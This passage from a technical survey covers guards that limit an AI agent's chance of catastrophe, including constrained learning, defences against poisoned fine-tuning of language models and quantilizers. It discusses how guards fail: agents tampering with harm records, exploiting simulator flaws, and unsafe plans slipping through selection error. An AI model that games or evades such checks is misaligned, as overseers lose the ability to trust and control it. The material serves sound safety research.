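The main experiment was far from that range. The learner controlled a battery in a simulated power network with 14 connection points, and the harm was overloaded transmission lines. The limit allowed the accumulated overload to exceed a threshold in at most 15% of runs. With 1,500 samples per state-action pair, the learner returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best permitted policy every time.

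Lu and Yi compared this with a learner whose limit on average overload was low enough to guarantee the 15% by Markov's inequality. That learner returned no policy with up to 10,000 samples per pair. With perfect knowledge of the network, the best policy under its limit earned only 0.2% less reward than the best policy under the chance constraint, so the main advantage of the chance constraint in this test was that it needed much less data.

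A second method adjusts a policy directly from sampled runs, without a transition model, and then tests the policy on fresh runs. Its safety margin can be at most half of δ. For a limit of 0.001 and 95% confidence, the formula for the final test requires about 30 million runs. The formula holds for events of any frequency, but a test designed for rare events could need far fewer runs.

### Using the mean and variance

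Tangri and Calliess avoid estimating the violation probability at all. Their method, Canary, uses *Cantelli's inequality*, which bounds the probability of a large cost using only the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the total cost:

$$\Pr(C\ge \ell)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}\qquad\text{for }\mu<\ell$$

The right-hand side is at most δ if the level ℓ is at least √(1/δ − 1) standard deviations above the mean. For δ = 0.02 that is 7 standard deviations, for 0.001 about 32, and for one in a million about 1,000. No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter, but for most distributions this one is much higher than the true probability. For example, plan C has a cost of 1,000 if there is a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. If ℓ is 100, the true probability that the cost exceeds ℓ is 0.0001, and the bound is about 0.01.

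To train on the variance, the learner needs the average of the squared total cost, which is not a sum of terms that each depend on one step alone. But if the agent keeps track of its running total *y*, a step with cost *c* raises the square from *y*² to (*y* + *c*)², an increase of 2*yc* + *c*². The learner can treat this increase as the step's cost and then apply a restricted update like CPO's.

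The advantage is that every run with any cost helps to estimate the mean and variance, even if its cost is far below the limit. The relative variance is about 1/(*fN*), where *f* is the share of runs with some cost, and it doesn't grow as δ shrinks. This works well for costs like energy use, which builds up in every run. If the only cost is the catastrophe itself, *f* is the probability of catastrophe and the advantage disappears. A batch without a catastrophe then has a mean and variance of zero, so the policy passes. The method therefore needs a graded cost that rises before a catastrophe happens.

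Tangri and Calliess tested it with a 2% limit in three simulated environments. A four-legged walker could use at most 150 units of energy, a robot travelling to a target could incur at most 100 penalty units in hazardous areas, and an agent crossing a frozen lake could step on icy tiles at most five times. The table shows the violation rate, averaged over the second half of training and 30 repetitions, with the average reward in brackets.

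| Method | Walker | Hazardous areas | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 69.4% (1,321) | 51.2% (69.0) | 30.8% (1.00) |
| CPO with a chance constraint | 3.0% (203) | 6.0% (12.1) | 4.1% (0.96) |
| CVaR limit with a multiplier | 4.8% (48) | 4.5% (7.3) | 35.4% (1.00) |
| CVaR limit with restricted updates | 3.8% (123) | 1.5% (6.4) | 2.0% (0.93) |
| Canary | 0.2% (81) | 1.1% (4.0) | 1.6% (0.67) |

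Canary was the only method with an average violation rate below 2% in all three environments. Its rate was at most 2% in every repetition with the walker and in 87% of repetitions in each of the other two. Keeping violations this low usually reduced its reward, by about a third on the frozen lake.

However, the method's guarantee mostly did not apply. With the walker and in the hazardous areas, no repetition satisfied the Cantelli condition, which requires the limit to be at least 7 standard deviations above the mean. It was typically 6.1 above with the walker and 5.0 in the hazardous areas. The policies mostly stayed below 2% anyway because the condition is stricter than necessary to keep violations below that rate. A designer could not have relied on this in advance, but assuming a normal distribution would have been much worse. Under that assumption, the predicted violation rate at 6.1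 standard deviations is about two million times lower than the walker's actual rate.

### Training under a CVaR limit

Lee and colleagues use the optimized certainty equivalents from the section on average losses, mainly CVaR. For a fixed cut-off *t*, a CVaR limit is an ordinary limit on the average of *t* plus the scaled excess over *t*. The program can therefore use a multiplier to include the limit in the reward, then train any standard learner on the result. Once the learner finds a good policy, the program adjusts the multiplier and the cut-off and trains it again. This takes a lot of computing, because each adjustment needs a nearly optimal policy. Lee and colleagues prove that replacing the limit with a multiplier leaves the best achievable result unchanged if, for every cut-off in some range around the best one, some policy meets the limit with room to spare. They do not prove that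 training reaches that result, and because the problem is non-convex, the learner may settle on a policy that is only locally optimal.

They tested it on four navigation tasks in which a simulated robot had to follow rules such as avoiding obstacles. Without a limit, the robot broke a rule in between 38 and 207 steps per episode. With the limit, it broke no rules in the last ten episodes of every task. Reward fell in three of the tasks, from 24.3 to 2.6 in the worst case, and rose in the fourth. Violations were very common before training, and ten episodes are too few to show whether they became rare. A robot that broke a rule in one episode in ten would still have a 35% chance of completing ten episodes without a violation.

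A cautious learner can also fail to learn the task. In a maze used by McCarthy and colleagues, a short path to the goal usually brings a small loss but has a small chance of a very large one when a guard appears. A longer path has a fixed loss within the limit. A learner with a CVaR limit should take the long path, but when the guard was rare enough, it took neither path and never reached the goal. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the loss on the long path early on and then didn't explore enough to correct the mistake.

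They fix this with a separate exploration policy that makes optimistic assumptions about both reward and cost wherever the learner is uncertain. With it, the learner found the long path. Such optimism is reasonable in a simulator, but in the real world it would lead the learner to try actions because nobody knows how much harm they do.

### Fine-tuning language models

For a language model, a run is usually one reply to one prompt. Entesari and Fazlyab's constraint, described earlier, lets at most 5% of safety examples get worse by more than a margin τ, measured as the fall in the safe answer's log probability. In the main experiments τ was 0.1, which makes a safe answer about 10% less likely.

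Counting examples gives a step function, which is useless for training because a small change in the model usually doesn't change the count. They replace it with a ramp. If Δ is the fall in log-probability for one of *n* examples, the constraint becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(1+\beta(\Delta_i-\tau),\,0\big)\ \le\ 0.05$$

Like the curves of Nemirovski and Shapiro, the ramp is never below the step function, so the average can't understate the true share. With β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the 1 and the βτ cancel, and the constraint requires the average fall to be at most 0.005, counting any improvement as zero. So in these experiments the chance constraint was in effect a strict limit on the average safety loss, except that gains on some examples could not offset losses on others.

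To enforce the constraint, the program corrects the direction of each training step. Write *L* for the fine-tuning loss and *g* for the left-hand side of the constraint minus 0.05. An ordinary step moves against the gradient of *L*. If this would raise *g* too quickly, the program subtracts just enough of *g*'s gradient:

$$-\nabla L-\mu\,\nabla g,\qquad \mu=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\kappa g-\nabla g\cdot\nabla L}{\lVert\nabla g\rVert^{2}}\right)$$

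The constant κ sets how fast the model may approach the limit. μ plays the role of the multiplier, but the program recalculates it at each step rather than increasing it in response to violations. The guarantee holds for exact gradients, but noise from small batches can still push the model over the limit. Each step also takes roughly twice as long.

The experiments used two Qwen models and one Llama model, each with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each model on safe answers, then fine-tuned it to judge the sentiment of film reviews, sort news stories by topic or solve school mathematics problems. Half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful prompts with harmful replies. They then gave each model 700 new harmful prompts and used a classifier to count the harmful replies. The table shows the range of results across the three tasks.

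| Model | Before the poisoned fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion | 35% | 55–64% | 34–36% |
| Qwen, 9 billion | 55% | 67–68% | 54–55% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 79% | 89–92% | 78–79% |

The constraint kept harm at about its earlier level, as intended. The share of poisoned examples made little difference. For the smaller Qwen model on film reviews, raising that share from 5% to 50% increased harmful replies only from 31% to 34%.

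Entesari and Fazlyab's method had the lowest harm in only four of the nine combinations of model and task, although they conclude that it consistently outperforms the seven other defences they tried. Either SafeLoRA or AsFT had lower harm in the other five, often by less than the variation between repetitions. Its advantage was clearer in mathematics, where the constrained models kept harm near its earlier level and solved more problems than models using SafeLoRA or AsFT. The smaller Qwen model solved 27% of problems with their method, 14% with either SafeLoRA or AsFT, and 63% with ordinary fine-tuning.

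This harm was not rare, since between a third and four-fifths of the replies were harmful even with the constraint. A limit on deterioration also preserves the model's existing faults. Initial safety training had raised the share of harmful replies from 43% to 55% for the larger Qwen model and from 55% to 79% for the Llama model, and the constraint then held the models at those higher levels.

Two other studies optimize the tail of worst outcomes directly instead of setting a limit on it. Both start from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a language model learns to produce replies that score well on a model of human preferences. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) first train on all the replies in each batch, then gradually narrow the training to the lowest-scoring ones. They start with the whole batch because a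 model trained only on failures never learns what a good reply looks like.

The experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the method's average sentiment score was −0.44, compared with −1.16 for ordinary training and −2.61 for the original model. On two tests of toxic language, where higher scores are better, the method raised the score from 1.69 to 2.06 on one and from 2.56 to 2.83 on the other. The text became slightly less fluent. The harm was negative or toxic wording, and in tests of different settings the tail was the worst 20% to 40% of replies.

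Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that takes the size of the tail as an input, so users can choose how cautious it should be. They trained it on tails from the worst 10% to the worst 90% of replies and tested it at sizes in between. The main tests used a model with 70 million parameters and measured harmfulness, sentiment and toxicity. On harmfulness, where higher scores are safer, the model averaged 8.54 over its worst 20% of replies. A model trained only for that tail scored 8.58, and one trained for the worst 90% scored 5.57. Stating the desired level of caution in the prompt, without training, gave 0.98.

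Both methods make bad replies less bad, but neither guarantees keeping them within a particular limit. The strictest setting in either study concerns one reply in ten, and the catastrophes a guard is meant to prevent are rarer than that. An adjustable risk level is also a poor guard if the user can relax it.

### Agents whose losses have a cut-off

Training can also change an agent's attitude to risk without anyone intending it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in *survival bandits*, where an agent makes repeated choices until its budget runs out. The agent can't lose more than it has left, so any further loss falls on someone else.

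In their example, an AI assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the conversation ends if satisfaction falls to zero. The assistant can ask a harmless question, which always adds 1. It can give a moderate answer, with a 90% chance of adding 10 and a 10% chance of losing 20. Or it can give an extreme answer, with a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. Suppose satisfaction stands at 10 and one round remains:

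| Action | True expected value | Expected value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent can lose at most 10, so losses of 20 and 100 each count as a loss of 10 for it. It gives the extreme answer and accepts a 5% chance of the worst outcome, although it only maximises expected value and has no preference for risk.

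When many rounds remain, the same cut-off makes the agent cautious. If 1,000 rounds worth about 7 each remain, a 5% chance of ending the conversation lowers the expected total by about 350. The agent therefore asks harmless questions to build up its budget, even though a moderate answer would be better for the user. Once the budget is large enough, the cut-off no longer matters and the agent gives moderate answers. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of all three results.

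A larger penalty doesn't help near the cut-off. If the penalty for the worst outcome is 1,000 instead of 100, the agent still loses only 10. The designer can instead raise the reward for other outcomes, but this is sure to work only if some safe action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. Here the harmless question meets this condition, but the moderate answer does not, because the extreme answer is also likely to satisfy the user.

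Many training environments have this kind of cut-off, because they end the run when the agent fails. The agent then loses only the reward it would have collected later, however much damage the failure would do outside the simulator. A guard with its own loss scale avoids the problem only if the loss includes damage after the run ends.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models from 2024 and 2025 a gamble. Each model started with 1 dollar, and in each round it could take a sure gain of 1 dollar or toss a coin to win or lose 10 dollars. Going broke ended the game. With three rounds, tossing first leads to an expected final total of 6.88 dollars, compared with 6.50 for taking the sure gain first. The three models trained to reason at length chose the coin when they had plenty of time to think and the sure gain when told to think briefly. The other two always took the sure gain.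 With ten rounds, all five models took the sure gain. The check was informal and did not measure how often each model made each choice.

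## What the catastrophe model has to get right

In the three-plan example, plan C's catastrophe risk of 0.0001 was given. A real agent has to get such a figure from a *catastrophe model*, which is whatever the agent or its designers use to decide which outcomes are catastrophic and how likely a plan makes them. A *misspecification* is a mismatch between this model and the world. The model can define catastrophe badly, leave out some ways to cause one, or give the wrong probabilities.

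### Which outcomes count

A train accident at Kaprun in Austria killed 155 people, and the regional governor called it a catastrophe. Road accidents killed 552 people in Austria in 2010, but few people would call those deaths a catastrophe. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* uses this contrast to compare three definitions of catastrophe.

Martin Peterson defines an outcome as catastrophic if its utility is at or below some threshold. This definition is the closest to the event in a chance constraint, but whether a set of deaths counts as catastrophic then depends on how the designer divides up the outcomes, as in the asbestos example. Suppose a guard limits the probability of an outcome with at least 100 deaths, and a higher speed limit would cause 155 extra deaths over four months, nearly all in separate crashes. The higher speed limit passes if each crash is an outcome, but fails if the outcome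 is everything that follows from the decision.

Ralph Keeney's definition compares risks rather than classifying outcomes. If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with more deaths and a lower probability is more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. A CVaR limit only partly follows this ranking. At α = 0.99, CVaR is 100 for the one-in-a-million risk and 1 for the certain death, but it is also 100 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a thousand deaths, which is less catastrophic than the one-in-a-million risk by Keeney's definition. Stefánsson adds that Keeney's definition needs precise probabilities, which nobody has for the risks from AI.

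Richard Posner's definition of catastrophe requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems discontinuous with what came before. The train accident fits that definition, but a safeguard based on it would miss any harm that builds up slowly.

The number of deaths may also be the wrong measure of a catastrophe. Stefánsson describes a remote village with two doctors. The death of one would be tragic, but the death of both would be a catastrophe, because the village would struggle to attract new ones. A guard that only counts deaths would treat the deaths of both doctors the same as any other two deaths.

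### Wrong probabilities and missing paths

Suppose the definition is right, but the model puts plan C's risk at 0.0001 when the true risk is 0.002. A guard with a limit of 0.001 accepts the plan, although its risk is twice the limit. With a stricter limit of δ = 0.00005, the guard would reject C even on the model's estimate.

Now suppose 0.0001 is correct for the catastrophes in the model, but the model leaves out another kind with a probability of 0.003. The total risk is about 0.0031, and the guard does nothing about most of it. A stricter limit doesn't help, because the model in effect gives the missing kind a probability of zero. If plan A has the same hidden risk, it passes even a limit of zero.

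*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a historical example of a missing path. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the device produced 15. They understood the physics, but their model neglected lithium-7, which contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

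Ord and colleagues' main point is that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

$$\Pr(X)=\Pr(X\mid A)\Pr(A)+\Pr(X\mid \text{not }A)\Pr(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. This restricts how low a limit a single argument can support. With the same chance of a flaw, keeping the overall risk below a δ of one in a million requires the risk given a flaw to be below one in a thousand, and the argument itself can't establish that.

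A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also examine a particle collider's safety analysis, which put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real gap after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis had relied on the Earth's survival so far as evidence, but nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction.

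A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a billion. Ord and colleagues recommend several independent arguments, so that one can still hold if another fails. Designers of a guard could likewise build several catastrophe models. If each of two models has a 5% chance of omitting an important path, and their gaps are independent, the chance that both omit it is only 0.25%. But models trained on the same data will probably omit many of the same paths.

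One objection is that this reasoning proves too much, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. A limit on the risk that an agent adds, compared with inaction, uses the same cancellation. The reply is weaker for a novel plan, because people have much more experience of the world without it.

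### Searching for plans that pass

An agent that searches for plans that pass the guard tends to find ones whose risk the model underestimates, which is called *selection error*. Suppose it has 1,000 plans, each with a true risk of 0.002, and tests each in 1,000 simulated runs. Every plan exceeds the limit of 0.001, but a plan passes if its runs contain at most one catastrophe. This happens by chance 40.6% of the time, so about 406 plans pass.

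A stricter test helps. If the designer requires zero catastrophes in 3,000 runs, only two or three of the 1,000 plans pass. But the agent can undo this by considering more plans. Suppose exactly ten of the available plans are safe, with a risk of 0.0001, and all the others have a risk of 0.002:

| Plans considered | Safe plans that pass | Unsafe plans that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 25 |
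| 100,000 | 7 | 246 |

A modest goal doesn't prevent this. A satisficer that tests the 100,000 plans in random order and stops at the first one that passes picks an unsafe plan 97% of the time, because safe plans are rare among the candidates.

Decision analysts call a closely related effect the *optimizer's curse*, a term from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). In their example, three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, to 0.54 when they are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because an error in their original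 simulation gave 0.22 for a separation of one unit.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with prior knowledge of how good such options usually are. An agent that knows that only ten of its 100,000 plans are safe can calculate that a plan that passed its simulations is still 97% likely to be unsafe. It can then run another 3,000 simulations on each plan that passed. On average, five or six safe plans and fewer than one unsafe plan pass again.

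Fresh simulations correct for luck, but not for errors in the simulator. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a simulator flaw that keeps the plan's catastrophes from appearing in simulations. An agent that considers ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding one like this. An agent that considers 10,000 will find about ten, and they will pass every simulated test. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions systems that were trained to swim or walk in simulated worlds but instead got free energy from errors in the collision physics.

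### A cautious Bayesian limit

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues proposed a guard that allows for uncertainty about the model itself. The agent considers many theories, each of which gives a probability of harm for every action. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which the agent updates according to how well the theory predicts what it observes. The guard then relies on a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

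Suppose one theory has 99% of the weight and gives a plan a risk of 0.00001, while another has 1% and gives it a risk of 0.05. The weighted average is about 0.0005, which is below a limit of 0.001, so the plan would pass. The cautious guard uses 0.05 instead and rejects the plan.

If the weights are accurate, the average is the better guide, because about 51 in 100,000 such plans would end in catastrophe, which is within the limit. But the weights may be wrong, which is a reason for caution. If the pessimistic theory deserved 5% of the weight, the average would be 250 in 100,000, well above the limit.

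Bengio and colleagues' simpler rule applies to independent data, where every observation is a separate draw from the same distribution. The guard picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. In the example, the pessimistic theory's product is about 0.0005 and the other theory's is about 0.00001, so the guard picks the pessimistic one. Bengio and colleagues prove that after enough observations, the harm probability under the chosen theory is at least as high as the true one. With independent data, the true theory's weight approaches 1, so from some point on no other theory has more weight. If the guard then picks a different theory, that theory has a smaller weight than the true theory but a product at least as large, so its harm probability can't be lower. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and before that point the guard may rely on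 a theory that is too optimistic.

An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because what it sees depends on what it does. The true theory's weight may then never approach 1, but with probability at least 1 − η, it never falls below η times its prior value. This holds because the expected value of the weight's reciprocal never increases. Bengio and colleagues compare the reciprocal to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a one-in-20 chance of rising 20-fold, an investor could make an expected profit by buying the stock and waiting for that rise.

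For dependent data, the guard therefore keeps every theory with enough weight. It ranks the theories by weight, and keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction θ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. If θ is less than η times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − η, for every action at every step,

$$\Pr(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}}\ \Pr(\text{harm}\mid\tau)$$

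If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.01 and the designer accepts a 5% chance that the bound fails, θ must be below 0.0005. With a θ that small, the guard keeps the pessimistic theory in the example and rejects the plan, whereas at θ = 0.02 it would drop that theory and accept the plan.

But nothing limits the risk if the bound fails, so a designer who wants a total risk below 0.001 needs η below 0.001, which requires θ below 0.00001. A smaller θ also takes more computation, because the guard has to search all the theories it keeps for the most pessimistic one. If the leading theory has half the weight, the guard may keep up to about 1,400 theories at θ = 0.0005 and about 70,000 at θ = 0.00001.

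### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guards in a game where an agent chooses repeatedly among ten options. Each option has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn a reward. The agent starts with equal weight on each of the 1,024 possible lists. Every reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the game. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best option, so pursuing reward conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 steps, and the results cover 10,000 games.

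Each guard blocked any option whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a cutoff:

| How the guard estimated the chance | Result |
|---|---|
| Used the true probability | Almost no explosions at low cutoffs, many at 0.1 |
| Averaged over the theories | No explosions at low cutoffs, many at higher ones |
| Rule for independent data | Few explosions, little reward |
| Rule for dependent data, θ near 0 | Few explosions, little reward |
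| Rule for dependent data, θ near 1 | Many explosions |

With intermediate values of θ, the rule for dependent data performed about as well as the average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with less reward. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule is better in practice. The guarantee also covers only very cautious settings, because each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024. A 95% guarantee requires θ below about 0.00005, and there is no guarantee above about 0.001. When θ was large, the rule usually underestimated the danger of options with a true explosion probability of 50%.

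Even the guard that used the true probability allowed many explosions at a cutoff of 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### If no theory is true

All of these bounds require the true theory to have some prior weight. The bandit game guaranteed this, since the hidden list was always one of the 1,024. In the real world, the agent may not have considered any theory that is entirely correct.

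Bengio and colleagues use a coin-tossing example to show what can go wrong. To restate it in terms of risk, suppose a machine fails half the time, but the agent considers only two theories, with failure rates of 10% and 90%, and starts with equal weight on each. Every failure multiplies the odds of the 90% theory by nine, and every success divides them by nine, so the weights never settle. Whenever successes are ahead by four, the 90% theory has a weight of about 0.00015, so a guard with θ = 0.0005 drops it and puts the risk at 10%. This keeps happening however much data the agent collects.

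When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weight instead moves to the theories closest to the truth, meaning those that best predict the observations as a whole. These theories can still be badly wrong about a rare harm. A theory that is right about everything except one missing path to catastrophe will predict very well until the catastrophe happens. The cautious rule can therefore correct for a wrong probability or for a path that only some theories include, but not for a path that they all leave out.

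The rule can also handle some uncertainty about the definition of harm, because the definition can differ between theories. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when somebody records it. The two make the same predictions as long as the records are accurate, so the data favour neither. If the agent tampers with the records, the data start to favour the theory about records, which is the wrong one. With a small enough θ, the guard very probably keeps both theories until the first tampering. If the correct theory also counts tampering as harm, the guard can block the first attempt.

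In their 2026 follow-up, Bengio and colleagues define safety relative to the beliefs that the data support, not the truth, and they leave open whether the data are good enough to reveal the relevant hazards. Their theorem bounds the probability that training produces a harm predictor whose errors add up to a harmful outcome. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by how much training can increase that share. They argue that both factors are small, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The theorem doesn't cover isolated mistakes, although one may be enough for a guard to accept a catastrophic plan.

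### The cost of refusing

If the pessimistic theory in the earlier example is wrong, the guard blocks a plan with a risk of only 0.00001. Under the rule for independent data, it would take 77 harmless trials of the plan to reduce that theory's weight enough for the guard to allow the plan. The guard blocks those trials too, and it should, because if the pessimistic theory were true, they would have a 98% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Other observations can help the agent distinguish the two theories only if the theories make different predictions about something it can safely observe.

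Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe actions, which would supply some of the missing trials. A bounded-goal agent also loses less than a maximiser when the guard rejects a plan, because it needs only one acceptable plan. In the three-plan example, it can do without plan C as long as the guard accepts plan A.

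### Limits for a whole set of distributions

Instead of weighting theories, the designer can require the limit to hold for every probability distribution in a chosen set. Stefánsson describes a similar rule for expected utility. If the probability of a climate catastrophe is somewhere between 10% and 20%, a decision-maker can judge each option by its lowest expected utility over that range. A *distributionally robust* chance constraint applies the same idea to a limit on probability:

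$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ P(E)\ \le\ \delta$$

The set 𝒫 often contains all distributions within some distance of a *nominal* distribution, such as the designer's best guess. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains that, for a broad class of distance measures, requiring the chance constraint to hold for every distribution in 𝒫 is the same as imposing an ordinary chance constraint on the nominal distribution with a different δ.

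The calculation is simplest if the distance is a ratio. Suppose no distribution in the set makes any event more than *M* times as probable as the nominal distribution does. Then any event with a nominal probability of at most δ/*M* has a probability of at most δ under every distribution in the set. With *M* = 5, a limit of 0.001 becomes 0.0002, and plan C still passes. In the earlier example, where C's true risk was 20 times the model's figure, *M* would have to be at least 20, so the limit would be at most 0.00005 and C would fail.

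Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, compared this ratio with four other distance measures. They took 25 normal distributions with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. For each measure, they found the nominal distribution that covered all 25 with the smallest set, and calculated what remained of a limit of 0.01:

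| Distance measure | Nominal probability allowed |
|---|---|
| Ratio | 0.0049 |
| χ² | 0.0003 |
| Kullback–Leibler, Hellinger or total variation | 0 |

With the last three measures, a plan with any nominal risk fails. Under total variation, for example, if the set includes every distribution that changes the probability of each event by up to 0.1, an event with a nominal probability of one in a billion may have a true probability of 0.1. The change that the ratio allows scales with the nominal probability, so the ratio always permits some nominal risk. In this test, it also allowed more risk than the other measures for every limit below about 0.4, which includes any limit a designer would set for catastrophes.

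But a finite ratio requires the nominal distribution to give a positive probability to everything that can happen. If the model leaves out a path to catastrophe, that path's nominal probability is zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by *M*. The ratio also compounds over time. If each step's probabilities can be wrong by a factor of 1.1, the probability of a particular sequence of 100 steps can be wrong by a factor of nearly 14,000. Keeping the true probability of catastrophe below 0.001 then requires a nominal probability below about 0.00000007. *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) applies robust limits to sequential decisions in which the distribution of rewards is uncertain.

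### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits harm without requiring a definition of harm. The designer chooses a base distribution over plans, such as how likely a human would be to carry out each one. The agent ranks the plans by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, with each plan weighted by its base probability. *New paper* (2015), a post by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, presents this as a formal version of satisficing.

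Restricting the choice to the top share *q* makes a plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The probability of any kind of catastrophe can therefore rise by at most the same factor:

$$\Pr_{\text{quantilizer}}(E)\ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\,\Pr_{\text{base}}(E)$$

If the base risk is 0.00001 and the agent chooses from the top 1%, the risk is at most 0.001. Suppose there are 100,000 equally likely plans and one is certain to cause a catastrophe. In the worst case, this plan is among the 1,000 with the highest utility, and the agent picks it one time in 1,000. The bound holds whether or not anyone thought of that kind of catastrophe. It also limits how often the agent exploits an error in a simulator. If one base plan in a million does so, the agent picks such a plan at most one time in 10,000.

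Carey explains why no other strategy gives a better guarantee against harm that the utility leaves out. If an agent makes some plan more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is in the base distribution, all the hidden harm may be in that plan. If the agent picks a plan that never occurs in the base distribution, that distribution gives no bound on the harm.

Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if the utility can leave out unlimited benefits as well as harms. Suppose 1% of the base plans do 1,000 units of hidden harm and another 1% do 1,000 units of hidden good. The harm and good cancel out on average across the base distribution, but the top 1% may consist entirely of the harmful plans. The bound on the probability of catastrophe still holds, because probabilities can't be negative and so can't cancel out.

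The main difficulty is finding a base distribution that is safe enough. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected harm. It also warns that the designer can keep improving performance by lowering *q*, and that the agent may eventually fail without warning. If only one base plan in a million accomplishes a hard task, the agent needs *q* to be about one in a million. With a base risk of 0.00001, the bound on the probability of catastrophe is 0.00001/0.000001 = 10, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

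Repeated choices weaken the bound too. If the agent quantilizes each of two steps at 1%, a sequence of actions can become 10,000 times as likely, and a base risk of 0.00001 can rise to 0.1. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this but requires a trusted distribution over them. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Unlike an ordinary satisficer, a quantilizer has some protection against becoming a maximiser. If humans would almost never hand a task to a maximiser, that plan has a very low base probability, and the quantilizer can raise it by at most a factor of 1/*q*. But *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep the same rule when it builds or modifies other agents.

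Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with human demonstrations: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In each task, the score given to the agent differed from what the designer wanted. Agents that maximised the score exploited this difference in all three tasks and did worse than quantilizers by the designer's standard. But quantilizers did substantially better than simple imitation of the demonstrations only with the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The tests measured average performance, not rare catastrophes. In a reply to a reader, a writer for the research organisation Forethought said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

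## Estimating catastrophes too rare to observe

A guard requires an estimate of the probability of an event that may never have happened in any test. Suppose the designer has defined the event correctly and can test the agent under the conditions in which people will use it. How small a probability can the tests establish?

### The rule of three

The simplest evidence is a clean record. If each of *n* independent trials has a probability *p* of catastrophe, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The designer can reject, with 95% confidence, any *p* that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves

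$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this *rule of three* to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. For an AI agent, 3,000 trials without a catastrophe support a limit of 0.001, and a limit of one in a million requires three million such trials. If each trial lasts an hour, three million take about 340 years, or four months with 1,000 copies working in parallel. A single catastrophe in *n* trials raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

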